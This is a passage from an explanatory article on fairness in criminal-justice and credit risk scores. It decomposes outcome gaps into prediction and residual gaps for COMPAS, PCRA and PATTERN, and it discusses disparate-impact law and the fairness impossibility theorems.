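The gap of +0.044 could be misleading because the three score categories are broad. In the low category, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of White defendants had a new arrest, a difference too large to be chance. The rates are closer for medium scores (56% and 53%) and high scores (75% and 73%). But a low score can be anything from 1 to 4. If Black defendants in that category tend to have 3s and 4s while White defendants have more 1s, their arrest rates should differ even if Black and White defendants with the same score are arrested at the same rate.

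Flores and colleagues avoided this problem by using all ten score levels. They fitted logistic regressions to predict rearrest from age, sex and race, with and without the score, to test whether race still predicted rearrest once the score was known. Without the score, Black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of rearrest of White defendants of the same age and sex. With the score included, the ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. If a White defendant has a 50% risk of rearrest, for example, a ratio of 1.09 means a risk of about 52% for a Black defendant with the same score, age and sex. The odds of rearrest also rose by about the same factor with each additional point for both races.

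Women's odds of recidivism were still 0.61 times those of men with the same score, age and race, a statistically significant difference. If a man has a 50% risk, this ratio implies a risk of about 38% for a comparable woman. So the over-prediction for women doesn't depend on the cut, unlike the apparent over-prediction for Black defendants.

These regressions adjust for age as well as the score, but a judge who reads only the score does not adjust for age. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) checks the score more directly by plotting the rate of new arrests at each score separately for Black and White defendants. The rates were similar, and Chouldechova concludes that COMPAS appears well calibrated by race, in the looser sense that equal scores go with equal arrest rates. She also mentions earlier tests of COMPAS and of a tool for federal offenders, which found signs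 of predictive bias by sex but not by race. The 2017 revision of the paper adds that false positive and false negative rates differ between Black and White defendants across the range of possible cutoffs.

ProPublica did report one sign that scores work differently by race. In a model of the time until rearrest, White defendants with high scores were 3.61 times as likely to be rearrested as those with low scores, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. The p-value for this difference was just under 0.06, and Flores and colleagues criticized ProPublica for treating the difference as a finding, especially in a sample of more than 10,000 people. The lower ratio also isn't evidence of over-prediction for Black defendants, because ProPublica found they had more new arrests than White defendants in every risk category. Their ratio is lower partly because Black defendants with low scores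 are rearrested more often than White defendants with low scores.

### What the Broward file leaves out

Even if the residual gap depends on the cut, race's large share of the prediction gap still needs an explanation. Using a different method, ProPublica similarly found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score after adjusting for prior offenses, age, sex, charge and later rearrest.

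In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker dispute that this reflects race itself. Mase and colleagues summarize the article as finding no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age would produce the same racial differences in error rates that ProPublica reported. An auditor therefore can't infer from those differences that a tool treats race in some special way.

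Race's share may include some of the effect of age and criminal history, because the cohort Shapley features are coarse. The middle age bin runs from 25 to 45, and the top bin for prior arrests includes everyone with more than ten.

The Broward data lack some relevant features. Mase and colleagues note that Northpointe trained COMPAS on more features than the data contain, and Tan and colleagues' comparison of transparent models also suggested that the tool uses other information. A missing variable could even reverse the sign of race's effect, so *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* draws no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair and leaves that problem to experts in the field.

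Flores and colleagues also object that ProPublica's analysis covers only people awaiting trial, while Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole. This is a good reason not to generalize from Broward County to COMPAS elsewhere, but it is a weaker defense of the county's own use of the scores, since the county was giving them to people awaiting trial. Mase and colleagues consider the data probably inadequate for judging the merits of COMPAS, and use them mainly because so many other researchers have.

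The outcomes have errors too. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that it had matched about 4% to the wrong records. ProPublica also made a larger error in choosing which defendants to include. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this by removing 998 of the 7,214 people, which lowers the rate of new arrests among Black and White defendants from 47% to 38%.

A correction of that size could change who appears over-predicted. Suppose the surplus people with new arrests were spread evenly across races and scores. Removing enough of them from the 5,278 defendants to lower the overall rate of new arrests to 38% would change the average residual from −0.053 to about −0.12 for Black defendants. For White defendants, it would fall from +0.060 to about zero, so they would no longer appear under-predicted. The residual gap would still be about −0.12 with the same yes-or-no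 calls.

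## What patterns appear in other risk tools in use?

With COMPAS, the sign of the residual gap between Black and White defendants depended on whether the auditor applied a cutoff to the score. The prediction and residual gaps had other combinations of signs in two tools used by the US federal government and in an older study of credit scores.

### A score gap with almost no residual gap

When someone starts a term of federal supervision after prison, a probation officer fills in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Its fifteen items, which don't include race or sex, add up to a score from 0 to 18. The score helps the officer decide how closely to supervise the person and which services to offer.

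Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, compared the scores and later arrests of 33,074 people (their abstract gives 34,794). To isolate race, they matched each Black person to a White person of the same sex and similar age and offense. Black people still scored 1.14 points higher on average, about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). Lowenkamp worked for the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which developed the tool.

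| Part of the PCRA | Black average | White average | Share of the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | 4.74 | 4.00 | 66% |
| Employment and education | 1.15 | 0.84 | 28% |
| Social networks | 1.12 | 1.05 | 6% |
| Attitudes | 0.13 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 0.22 | 0.25 | −3% |

The total is a sum, so each part's share of the gap comes from the difference between the two groups' averages on that part. The number of prior arrests makes up 43% of the difference in criminal history.

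Skeem and Lowenkamp tested whether a given score means the same thing for both groups, using the same kind of regression test that Flores and colleagues used for COMPAS. The test is based on the psychologist T. Anne Cleary's 1968 definition of test bias. They fitted four logistic regressions that predicted a new arrest from race alone, the score alone, the score and race, and finally the score, race and an interaction between them. The test finds no bias if neither race nor the interaction improves the prediction once the score is known. An interaction would mean that an extra point on the score matters more in one group than in the other. Because trivial differences can be statistically significant in such a large sample, they required a p-value below 0.001.

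Neither race nor the interaction improved the prediction of arrests by that standard. White people's odds of a new arrest were 0.72 times those of Black people with race alone in the model, and 0.92 times with the score included. At a ratio of 0.92, if a White person has a 27% risk, a Black person with the same score has a risk of about 29%. Overall, 31% of Black people and 24% of White people had a new arrest, an outcome gap of +0.07. That gap consists of a prediction gap of roughly +0.05 to +0.06 and a residual gap of +0.01 to +0.02.

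The score fits violent arrests a little less well. The rates were 9% for Black people and 6% for White people, and White people's odds were 0.83 times those of Black people with the same score. Roughly a third of this smaller outcome gap is therefore in the residuals. Skeem and Lowenkamp describe this residual part as a modest overestimate for White people.

They also tested each part of the PCRA separately, and the results show why removing a score gap doesn't remove a disparity. Black and White people have almost the same average score on substance abuse, so this part can't account for the difference in arrests. When it was the only predictor besides race, White people's odds of arrest were 0.69 times those of Black people, about the same as with no score. With criminal history instead, the ratio was 0.91. A tool made only of items like substance abuse would leave the whole outcome gap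 in the residuals.

### What the matching hides

The unmatched sample of 48,475 people is the one to use for auditing how the PCRA performs on the people it actually scores. Its score gap was 1.9 points, compared with 1.1 in the matched sample. Among people with the same score, White people's odds of arrest were 0.81 times as high as Black people's, and their odds of arrest for a violent offense were 0.74 times as high. Both differences were significant. For someone with a 27% risk, an odds ratio of 0.81 means a difference of about four percentage points. The tool therefore under-predicts for Black people relative to White people, and the prediction gap and residual gap are both positive.

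This is probably because the Black people in the unmatched sample were younger and more often male. Young age adds at most 2 points to the score and sex adds none, so the score probably captures only part of the extra risk associated with being young and male. This is the omitted-variable effect described earlier, and matching on age and sex removes most of it. The matched comparison is better for testing whether race itself changes what a score means, but it doesn't measure the residual gap in the tool's real caseload.

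In *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (2016), Skeem, John Monahan and Lowenkamp studied 14,310 people with PCRA scores. Women scored lower than men (d = 0.32), entirely because men had longer criminal histories. Women also had fewer arrests than men with the same score, so the tool over-predicts for women despite their lower scores. The prediction gap and the residual gap between women and men are therefore both negative.

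### PATTERN, the federal prison tool

The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a different tool, PATTERN, for people still serving their sentences. It has separate versions for men and women, each with one scale for general recidivism (any new arrest or return to federal prison within three years) and one for violent recidivism (a new arrest for violence). Points for age, criminal history, conduct in prison and completed programs place each person at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Eligible people can earn 10 days of credit toward earlier release or transfer for every 30 days they take part in programs. They can earn 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk on both scales, so over-prediction can keep someone in prison longer.

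The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year. The latest review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. *Federal Prisons* (2026), by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, calls it the most recent, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page lists no later one.

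The review applies the same four regressions as the PCRA study, with White people as the comparison group. It reports average marginal effects, meaning the average difference in predicted probability between a group and White people with the same score. Its statement that Black men were "over 6% less likely" to reoffend refers to a difference of 6.6 percentage points.

PATTERN points aren't probabilities, so the test can only detect over-prediction relative to White people. But the review's appendix gives the number of people and recidivists at each risk level, which is enough to calculate the gaps. As in the COMPAS calculation, the table below uses each level's observed recidivism rate as the prediction, calculated separately for each version of the tool. The last column gives the National Institute of Justice's estimates from the full score.

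| Compared with White people of the same sex | Outcome gap | Prediction gap | Residual gap | Difference at equal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, general | +0.068 | +0.113 | −0.045 | −0.066 |
| Hispanic men, general | −0.009 | +0.023 | −0.033 | −0.043 |
| Asian men, general | −0.155 | −0.055 | −0.100 | −0.093 |
| Native American men, general | +0.292 | +0.140 | +0.152 | +0.125 |
| Black men, violent | +0.118 | +0.068 | +0.050 | +0.049 |
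| Hispanic men, violent | +0.022 | +0.016 | +0.006 | +0.013 |
| Black women, general | −0.076 | −0.001 | −0.076 | −0.079 |
| Hispanic women, general | −0.060 | −0.006 | −0.054 | −0.044 |
| Native American women, general | +0.206 | +0.064 | +0.142 | +0.111 |

Some rows are off by 0.001 because of rounding. The last two columns have the same sign in every row. They differ somewhat in size because the four levels, like the COMPAS categories, are broad and don't capture differences in points within a level.

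The general tool overestimates the difference in reoffending between Black and White men. At every risk level, a smaller share of Black men than White men reoffended, for example 30% against 32% at low risk and 55% against 63% at medium risk. The tool rates Hispanic men as riskier than White men, although they reoffended slightly less often. It rates Asian men as the least risky group but still overestimates their risk, because it predicts too small a difference between them and White men. Native American men have by far the highest reoffending rate, 72%, and the tool predicts only about half of the difference between them and White men.

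The result for Black women is the easiest for an auditor to miss, because their average score on the general tool is almost the same as that of White women (20.5 compared with 20.3). But 27% of Black women reoffended, compared with 34% of White women, so almost all of the outcome gap is in the residuals.

The estimates for smaller groups are less certain. The review includes only 248 Native American women, and its 96 Asian women are too few for a useful row in the table.

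### Two residual gaps for the same men

PATTERN's general tool over-predicts risk for Black men, while its violent tool under-predicts it for the same men, scored from the same records. Among men the violent tool rated high risk, 43% of Black men and 32% of White men had a new arrest for violence, and Black men also had the higher rate at every other risk level. It would therefore be wrong to call PATTERN biased for or against Black men without naming the outcome.

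The two scales weight the records differently. The National Institute of Justice publishes the points for each item and the share of each group in each category, which is enough to divide the gap in average points between Black and White men among the items exactly, apart from rounding.

| Item | General scale | Violent scale |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history points | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Age | 4.1 | 2.3 |
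| History of violence | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Current violent offense | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| All other items | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Whole gap in points | 13.0 | 8.4 |

Criminal history makes up half of the gap on the general scale but less than a third on the violent scale. Its heavy weight may be why the general scale exaggerates the difference between the groups. The published figures can't confirm this because they don't show how often people with the same score but different criminal histories reoffended.

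Any shift in arrest patterns since the tool's developers collected their data can't fully explain the over-prediction. According to the review, over-prediction for Black women was already significant in the samples used to build and first test the tool. That over-prediction has since grown, from 6.9 points among people released in fiscal year 2018 to 7.9 points a year later. Over-prediction for Black men also grew, while for Hispanic men it fell from about 6 points to just over 4.

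Dividing scores at the line between low and medium risk enlarges the gaps, as the cut did with COMPAS. The general tool puts 59% of Black men and 38% of White men at medium or high risk. If an auditor treats that classification as a yes-or-no prediction, the prediction gap between them grows from +0.113 to +0.210 and the residual gap widens from −0.045 to −0.142. In 2022 the Justice Department moved the cut points, which reduced the racial difference in risk levels. Moving them changes who can earn the extra credit, but it can't correct a score that corresponds to different risks in different groups.

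All of these people left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, and the reviewers calculated their scores from older records. The results therefore show how the current scoring rules perform on a past population, but not how the tool has worked since staff began using it to make decisions. The Bureau is trying to collect data on reconvictions to use in place of arrests, but GAO considered it too soon to tell whether that would succeed.

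### Separate scales for men and women

PATTERN avoids the PCRA's problem with sex by giving women their own points and cut points. On the general tool, 31.4% of low-risk men and 33.7% of low-risk women reoffended, as did 58.9% of medium-risk men and 55.8% of medium-risk women. If the prediction for each risk level is the reoffending rate of men and women pooled, the outcome gap between women and men is −0.154, the prediction gap is −0.151 and the residual gap is −0.003. Women get much lower predictions, and these are right on average.

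But the women's version over-predicts for Black and Hispanic women relative to White women, and under-predicts for Native American women. These errors cancel in the average for all women, so an audit by sex alone wouldn't find them.

### Credit scores

The largest test outside criminal justice is a 2007 Federal Reserve Board report to Congress on credit scoring, now mainly of historical interest. It compared people's scores with their later repayment, using about 300,000 credit records from 2003 and 2004. Black borrowers had lower scores on average than White borrowers, which means higher predicted risk. They also fell behind on payments more often than their scores predicted, so both the prediction gap and the residual gap are positive when the outcome is failure to repay. Asian borrowers repaid better than predicted.

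A possible reason is that credit scores are noisier measures of default risk for minority and low-income borrowers, as Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), largely because these borrowers' credit files contain less information. Noisy inputs tend to make a model understate group differences, which matches the sign of the Federal Reserve's result. But the study examined the scores' precision, so it doesn't establish whether today's scores still have the residual gap found in 2003 and 2004.

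### The combinations of signs

The table below compares these cases with COMPAS. Group A is the group named first in each row, and a higher prediction always means a higher risk of the bad outcome. The table shows only the sign of the gap where the published figures don't allow a calculation on the probability scale.

| Tool | Groups | Outcome | Prediction gap | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
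| COMPAS, yes-or-no calls | Black, White | New arrest | +0.245 | −0.113 |
| COMPAS, observed rates for three categories | Black, White | New arrest | +0.088 | +0.044 |
| COMPAS, yes-or-no calls | Women, men | New arrest | −0.045 | −0.09 |
| PCRA, matched sample | Black, White | New arrest | About +0.05 | About +0.01 |
| PCRA, unmatched sample | Black, White | New arrest | Positive | Positive |
| PCRA | Women, men | New arrest | Negative | Negative |
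| PATTERN | Black men, White men | General recidivism | +0.113 | −0.045 |
| PATTERN | Black men, White men | Violent recidivism | +0.068 | +0.050 |
| PATTERN | Hispanic men, White men | General recidivism | +0.023 | −0.033 |
| PATTERN | Asian men, White men | General recidivism | −0.055 | −0.100 |
| PATTERN | Black women, White women | General recidivism | −0.001 | −0.076 |
| PATTERN | Women, men | General recidivism | −0.151 | −0.003 |
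| Credit scores, 2003–2004 | Black, White | Failure to repay | Positive | Positive |

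## What does a gap in predictions establish about unfairness?

A gap in average predictions establishes that, for at least some thresholds, decisions based on the score will flag a larger share of one group than of the other. If scores run from 0 to 1, a group's average score equals the share of its members above a threshold, averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. The prediction gap is therefore the difference between the two groups' flagged shares, averaged over the same thresholds. In the running example, thresholds below 0.2 flag everyone, thresholds above 0.6 flag nobody, and those in between flag 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The shares differ by 0.20 over 0.4 of the range, so the prediction gap is 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08.

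Chouldechova works out the consequences under a simple rule that gives flagged people the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum is 24 months longer than the minimum, people in A serve 4.8 months longer on average than people in B. Among people who would have had no new arrest, the difference is 5.6 months, because the false positive rate is 48% in A and 25% in B. In the Broward County data, the difference in false positive rates persisted even among defendants with few priors who faced only a misdemeanor charge.

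A group with higher scores bears a heavier burden only if a high score leads to something unwelcome. Chouldechova points out that the PCRA, the tool for federal supervision, is used partly to direct services to people, so a high score may bring a benefit.

None of this depends on whether the scores are accurate. Whether an accurate but unequal score is unfair is a matter of dispute.

### The case for demanding a justification

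Under the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that harms one group more than another can be illegal even if the difference is unintended. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that the doctrine prohibits only unjustified disparities. If the diploma had been necessary for the jobs, the same disparity would have been legal. On this view, a prediction gap is a reason to ask for an explanation, and whether the gap is unfair depends on that explanation.

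*Bias In, Bias Out* (Sandra Mayson, 2019) argues that accuracy is not enough to explain a gap in predictions. Prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past. If the predicted event was more common among Black people in past data, an accurate tool will predict it more often for Black people, and a judge who detains people with high scores will perpetuate that inequality. A judge who relies on intuition also perpetuates it, but less visibly.

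Mayson nevertheless opposes adjusting the scores to remove the gap. If arrests misstate offending, nobody knows the true rates well enough to correct the scores, and if arrests reflect offending accurately, adjusting the scores makes them wrong. She would rather offer people with high scores support instead of restraint wherever possible. Where no data fairly represent the crimes that matter, she thinks the state has no basis for using predictions to coerce anyone.

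### The case that the gap only reports base rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel start from the decision whether to detain someone. Suppose detaining a person has cost c and preventing a crime has benefit b. Detaining a person whose risk is r prevents a crime with probability r, so it is worthwhile only if r × b > c, or r > c/b. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one crime should use a threshold of 25%. If the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the same threshold applies to everyone, and the group with more high-risk members will have more people in detention.

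In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were later arrested for a violent offense. A model that is right on average for both groups must have a prediction gap of 9 percentage points. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped produce this difference, but consider it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying it accurately. They add that most violent crime involves people who know each other, so a lenient threshold for one group would mostly harm that group's neighborhoods.

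Their argument assumes that detention does the same social damage in both groups. Detaining Black defendants may do more, and they concede that this might justify separate thresholds. The argument also assumes that any error in the records of offending is the same size in both groups.

Predictions that match each group's base rate don't show that a tool is fair, either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and scores everyone by zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. In a numerical example, half of group A has a default risk of 0.6 and half has 0.2, while half of group B has 0.4 and half has 0.1. Each group lives in its own zip code, and the bank refuses anyone with a score above 0.3.

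| | Average score, A | Average score, B | Prediction gap | Refused in A | Refused in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risks | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 50% | 50% |
| Zip code only | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 100% | 0% |

Both scores are calibrated within groups, and both have a prediction gap equal to the outcome gap. Blurring the scores within each group does not change the group averages, so an auditor who looked only at the two gaps could not tell a fair lender from a redliner.

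### Infra-marginality

Auditors often look at error rates for further evidence, but these also depend on how risk is distributed in each group. Take the calibrated score used earlier to show the effect of a cut. Half of A scored 0.6 and half 0.3, while in B only a fifth scored 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 12.5% |
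| False negative rate | 33% | 67% |
| Outcome rate among those flagged | 60% | 60% |

The rule applies the same standard to everyone, and the scores are the true risks. But among people who wouldn't have had the outcome, those in A are almost three times as likely to be flagged as those in B, because more people in A have a high risk.

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The usual legal and economic tests of discrimination check whether people at the margin, who only just qualify for detention, have the same risk in each group. Error rates and selection rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold. A higher false positive rate may therefore mean that a group faces a stricter threshold, or only that it has a higher base rate.

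These averages can improve when a group's situation gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin to pursue minor drug cases that mostly involve Black people. In the example, suppose this adds 50 defendants with a risk of 0.1 to the 100 in group A. False alarms stay at 20, but the number of people without the outcome rises from 55 to 100, so the false positive rate falls from 36% to 20%. A's average prediction falls from 0.45 to 0.33, below B's 0.36. The prediction gap has changed sign and now seems to favor A, although nobody in A is better off and 50 more people face charges.

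A high false positive rate also doesn't show that a model has poor information about a group. The AUC, a common measure of how well scores separate people, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When Corbett-Davies and Goel modeled violent rearrest in Broward County, the AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants, even though the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then blurred the scores of Black defendants until the false positive rates were equal. By then, the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, and detention depended mostly on luck.

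*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) defines a measure of discrimination based on the single-threshold standard and proves that, within a margin, this measure falls as a classifier's accuracy rises. The result also holds for each group separately.

### US law in 2025 and 2026

The law firm Hinshaw explains in *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. Knappenberger (2026) describes the traditional steps of a claim in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The plaintiff first shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. If the employer answers that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, the plaintiff must identify a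 less discriminatory alternative. A prediction gap helps with the first step but has little bearing on the others.

Congress hasn't repealed that law, but the federal government has largely stopped pursuing claims of this kind. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights calls the order a fundamental misunderstanding of the law.

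Agencies then rewrote their rules:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, notes that the department may still treat unequal results as a sign of intentional discrimination.
- The Transportation Department made a similar change in June 2026, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
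- For lenders, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule removed the "effects test" from July 21, 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A lawsuit described in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* asks a federal court to throw the rule out.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, Knappenberger reports, with an opinion that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional and that Title VII covers only practices that show a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice, not outside factors, caused the disparity. A prediction gap that merely matched a difference in base rates would probably fail that test. Such opinions guide the executive branch but don't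 bind courts. By October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Former Democratic officials of the EEOC and the Labor Department have noted that private plaintiffs, states and cities can still bring disparate-impact claims against employers, according to HR Dive. However, the Supreme Court doesn't allow individuals to sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Someone who objects to a risk tool in a federally funded justice agency therefore has few options without evidence of intent. Equal protection claims under the Constitution also require a discriminatory purpose.

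The Supreme Court will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Maryland, where parents argue that the race-neutral policy deliberately disadvantages Asian American children. Balingit (2026) explains in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the case had been dismissed because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants.

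### What feature attribution adds

An auditor can use attribution to identify which inputs need justification. For example, criminal history accounts for two-thirds of the PCRA's score gap between Black and White people, so anyone defending that gap has to mainly defend the use of criminal history.

The size of a feature's share of the prediction gap doesn't show whether the feature is a legitimate ground for the decision. Suppose an employer's model ranks applicants by education alone. Independent fill-in assigns the whole gap to education, whether the job is surgery or sweeping floors. The gap may be lawful for the surgery job but is hard to defend for the sweeping job, for the reason the Court gave in *Griggs*. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that almost every commonly used input is somewhat correlated with a protected attribute, and that even a strong correlation may be acceptable, as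 with education in hiring.

An auditor can test part of the justification by checking whether the feature predicts the outcome within each group. Prior arrests pass this test in the running example, though they predict less strongly in A. But passing isn't sufficient, because a zip code may predict default in every group and still be an unfair reason to refuse a loan to someone with a good credit history.

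People also change their minds about which features are acceptable. In 2012 the EEOC issued guidance on best practices for employers who screen applicants by criminal record. In October 2026 it voted to rescind that guidance, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also presumes that background checks are related to the job. The vote would not change how much of a hiring model's gap is attributed to criminal records.

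Removing the feature with the largest share of the gap seldom removes the gap. Mayson argues that if the predicted event really is more common in one group, any accurate model will reproduce the difference through the remaining inputs. This happened in the census model when its reliance shifted from sex to marital status.

### What closing the gap costs

Whatever the justification, a developer can always force the average predictions to be equal. The identity then gives:

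outcome gap = 0 + residual gap

When average predictions are equal across groups, the residual gap equals the outcome gap. The outcome gap is only 0.02 in the running example, but it is 0.132 for the 5,278 Broward County defendants, so a version of COMPAS with equal average predictions would under-predict for Black defendants by 13 points relative to White defendants. The prediction gap and the residual gap can both be zero only if the base rates are equal, whatever the model or inputs.

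Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate how equalizing detention rates or false positive rates would change decisions in Broward County. If the threshold for detention is a 25% risk of violent rearrest, the least harmful way to detain equal shares of Black and White defendants is to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 16% for White defendants. Equal false positive rates need thresholds of 31% and 17%. (Their 2018 text gives the higher figure for White defendants, but this must be a slip, because the next sentences describe the threshold for White defendants as too strict and the one for Black defendants as too lenient.) Under either pair of thresholds, White defendants with a 20% risk would be detained, while Black defendants with a 30% risk would be released. If 25% is the right threshold, both decisions are mistakes, and the second mostly endangers people in the defendant's own community.

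In a 2023 revision, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three more coauthors argue more generally that policies satisfying formal fairness constraints are typically worse than some available alternative on every goal the policymaker cares about. This supports stating the goals directly, though a policymaker who values equal detention rates for their own sake could still accept doing worse on other goals.

### The impossibility theorems

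Equal error rates conflict with a zero residual gap for a similar reason. Suppose people with the outcome have the same average score, h, in both groups, and people without it have the same average score, l. Kleinberg and colleagues call these two conditions balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. A group with base rate p then has an average prediction of l + p × (h − l). Subtracting one group from the other gives:

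prediction gap = (h − l) × outcome gap

residual gap = (1 − (h − l)) × outcome gap

For example, let h be 0.6 and l be 0.3, with base rates of 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B. The average predictions are 0.45 and 0.39. The model predicts a difference of 0.06, but the real difference is 0.20, so the residual gap is 0.14. Any imperfect model with both kinds of balance understates the difference between the groups. The residual gap disappears only if the base rates are equal, or if h is 1 and l is 0, meaning the model predicts every case perfectly.

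Calibration within groups makes the residual gap zero, so calibration can't coexist with both kinds of balance except in those two cases. Kleinberg and colleagues proved this in 2016. The calculation above shows that a residual gap of zero is enough to cause the conflict, even without full calibration.

Chouldechova proved a related result for yes-or-no calls. In any group with base rate p:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

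PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The formula comes from counting false alarms in two ways. If PPV and the false negative rate are the same in both groups but the base rate p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. Chouldechova gives base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants in Broward County. With equal PPV and false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be 1.63 times the rate for White defendants. The disparity that ProPublica found is therefore what one should expect from a tool with the same PPV in both groups.

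### An accounting identity for unfairness

The theorems rule out perfection but don't say how much unfairness an imperfect model must have. Elzayn and Goldin answer this for models that are right on average at every score when both groups are pooled. They define:

- Miscalibration: at each score, the outcome rate in A minus the rate in B.
- Imbalance: among people with the same outcome, the average score in A minus the average in B.
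- Mean squared error: the average of the squared residuals, a measure of inaccuracy.

They add up the differences over all scores or outcomes, weighting each by the share of people who have that score or outcome, times A's share of those people, times B's share. For a yes-or-no outcome, the identity is:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it)

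They call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. Here it is for the running example, with the scores converted to the pooled rates of 0.54 and 0.20:

| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Imbalance among people with a new arrest | +0.0039 |
| Imbalance among people with no new arrest | +0.0125 |
| Miscalibration | −0.0120 |
| Total | +0.0044 |

The mean squared error is 0.204, and A makes up 51.4% of people with a new arrest and 49.2% of the others, which also gives 0.0044. The budget is much smaller than two of its parts because those parts have opposite signs. People in A score higher than people in B with the same outcome, but have a lower outcome rate at the high score. Elzayn and Goldin warn that such offsets are arithmetic and have no ethical significance, so a small budget doesn't show that a model treats the groups well.

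One step in their proof links this budget to the two gaps. Let Z be the score, and let G be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. Then:

Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(Z, G)

Cov stands for covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance of any quantity with G is that quantity's gap between the groups, multiplied by A's share of the population and by B's share. Dividing the equation by both shares turns its terms into the outcome gap, the residual gap and the prediction gap. In the example, dividing −0.012 by 0.25 gives a residual gap of −0.048 for the converted scores.

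The identity implies that more accurate models are usually fairer for yes-or-no outcomes, because they have less total unfairness across its terms. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one term to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total.

Elzayn and Goldin tested this with four kinds of model trained on the COMPAS data without race as an input. They didn't audit the COMPAS score itself. As they added features, the models became more accurate and total unfairness fell in line with the formula, although the terms' shares of it changed. They then applied standard fairness methods from two software packages. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and usually made the models less accurate. Penalizing imbalance among people who reoffended changed the imbalance among people who didn't reoffend enough to reverse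 its sign. Three other data sets, on income, credit and bank marketing, gave broadly similar results.

The link with accuracy weakens when the outcome is a quantity, such as income or the length of a hospital stay. The budget then depends on whether the model's errors are concentrated at outcome levels where one group is more common. A more accurate model can have a larger budget, and an imperfect model can have a budget of zero. In Elzayn and Goldin's example, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model predicts 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. Group A makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, and within each half the groups have the same outcomes. The model is calibrated in both groups and perfectly balanced, although it is usually wrong about individuals.

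The impossibility holds again if A's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and average predictions never change faster than the outcomes. The example breaks the second condition because predictions jump by 0.5 at the midpoint. Even in this example, average predictions differ between the groups, at 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. The simple identity between the three gaps holds for every kind of outcome, so equal average predictions would leave the whole outcome gap of 0.4 in the residuals.

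### Refitting PATTERN

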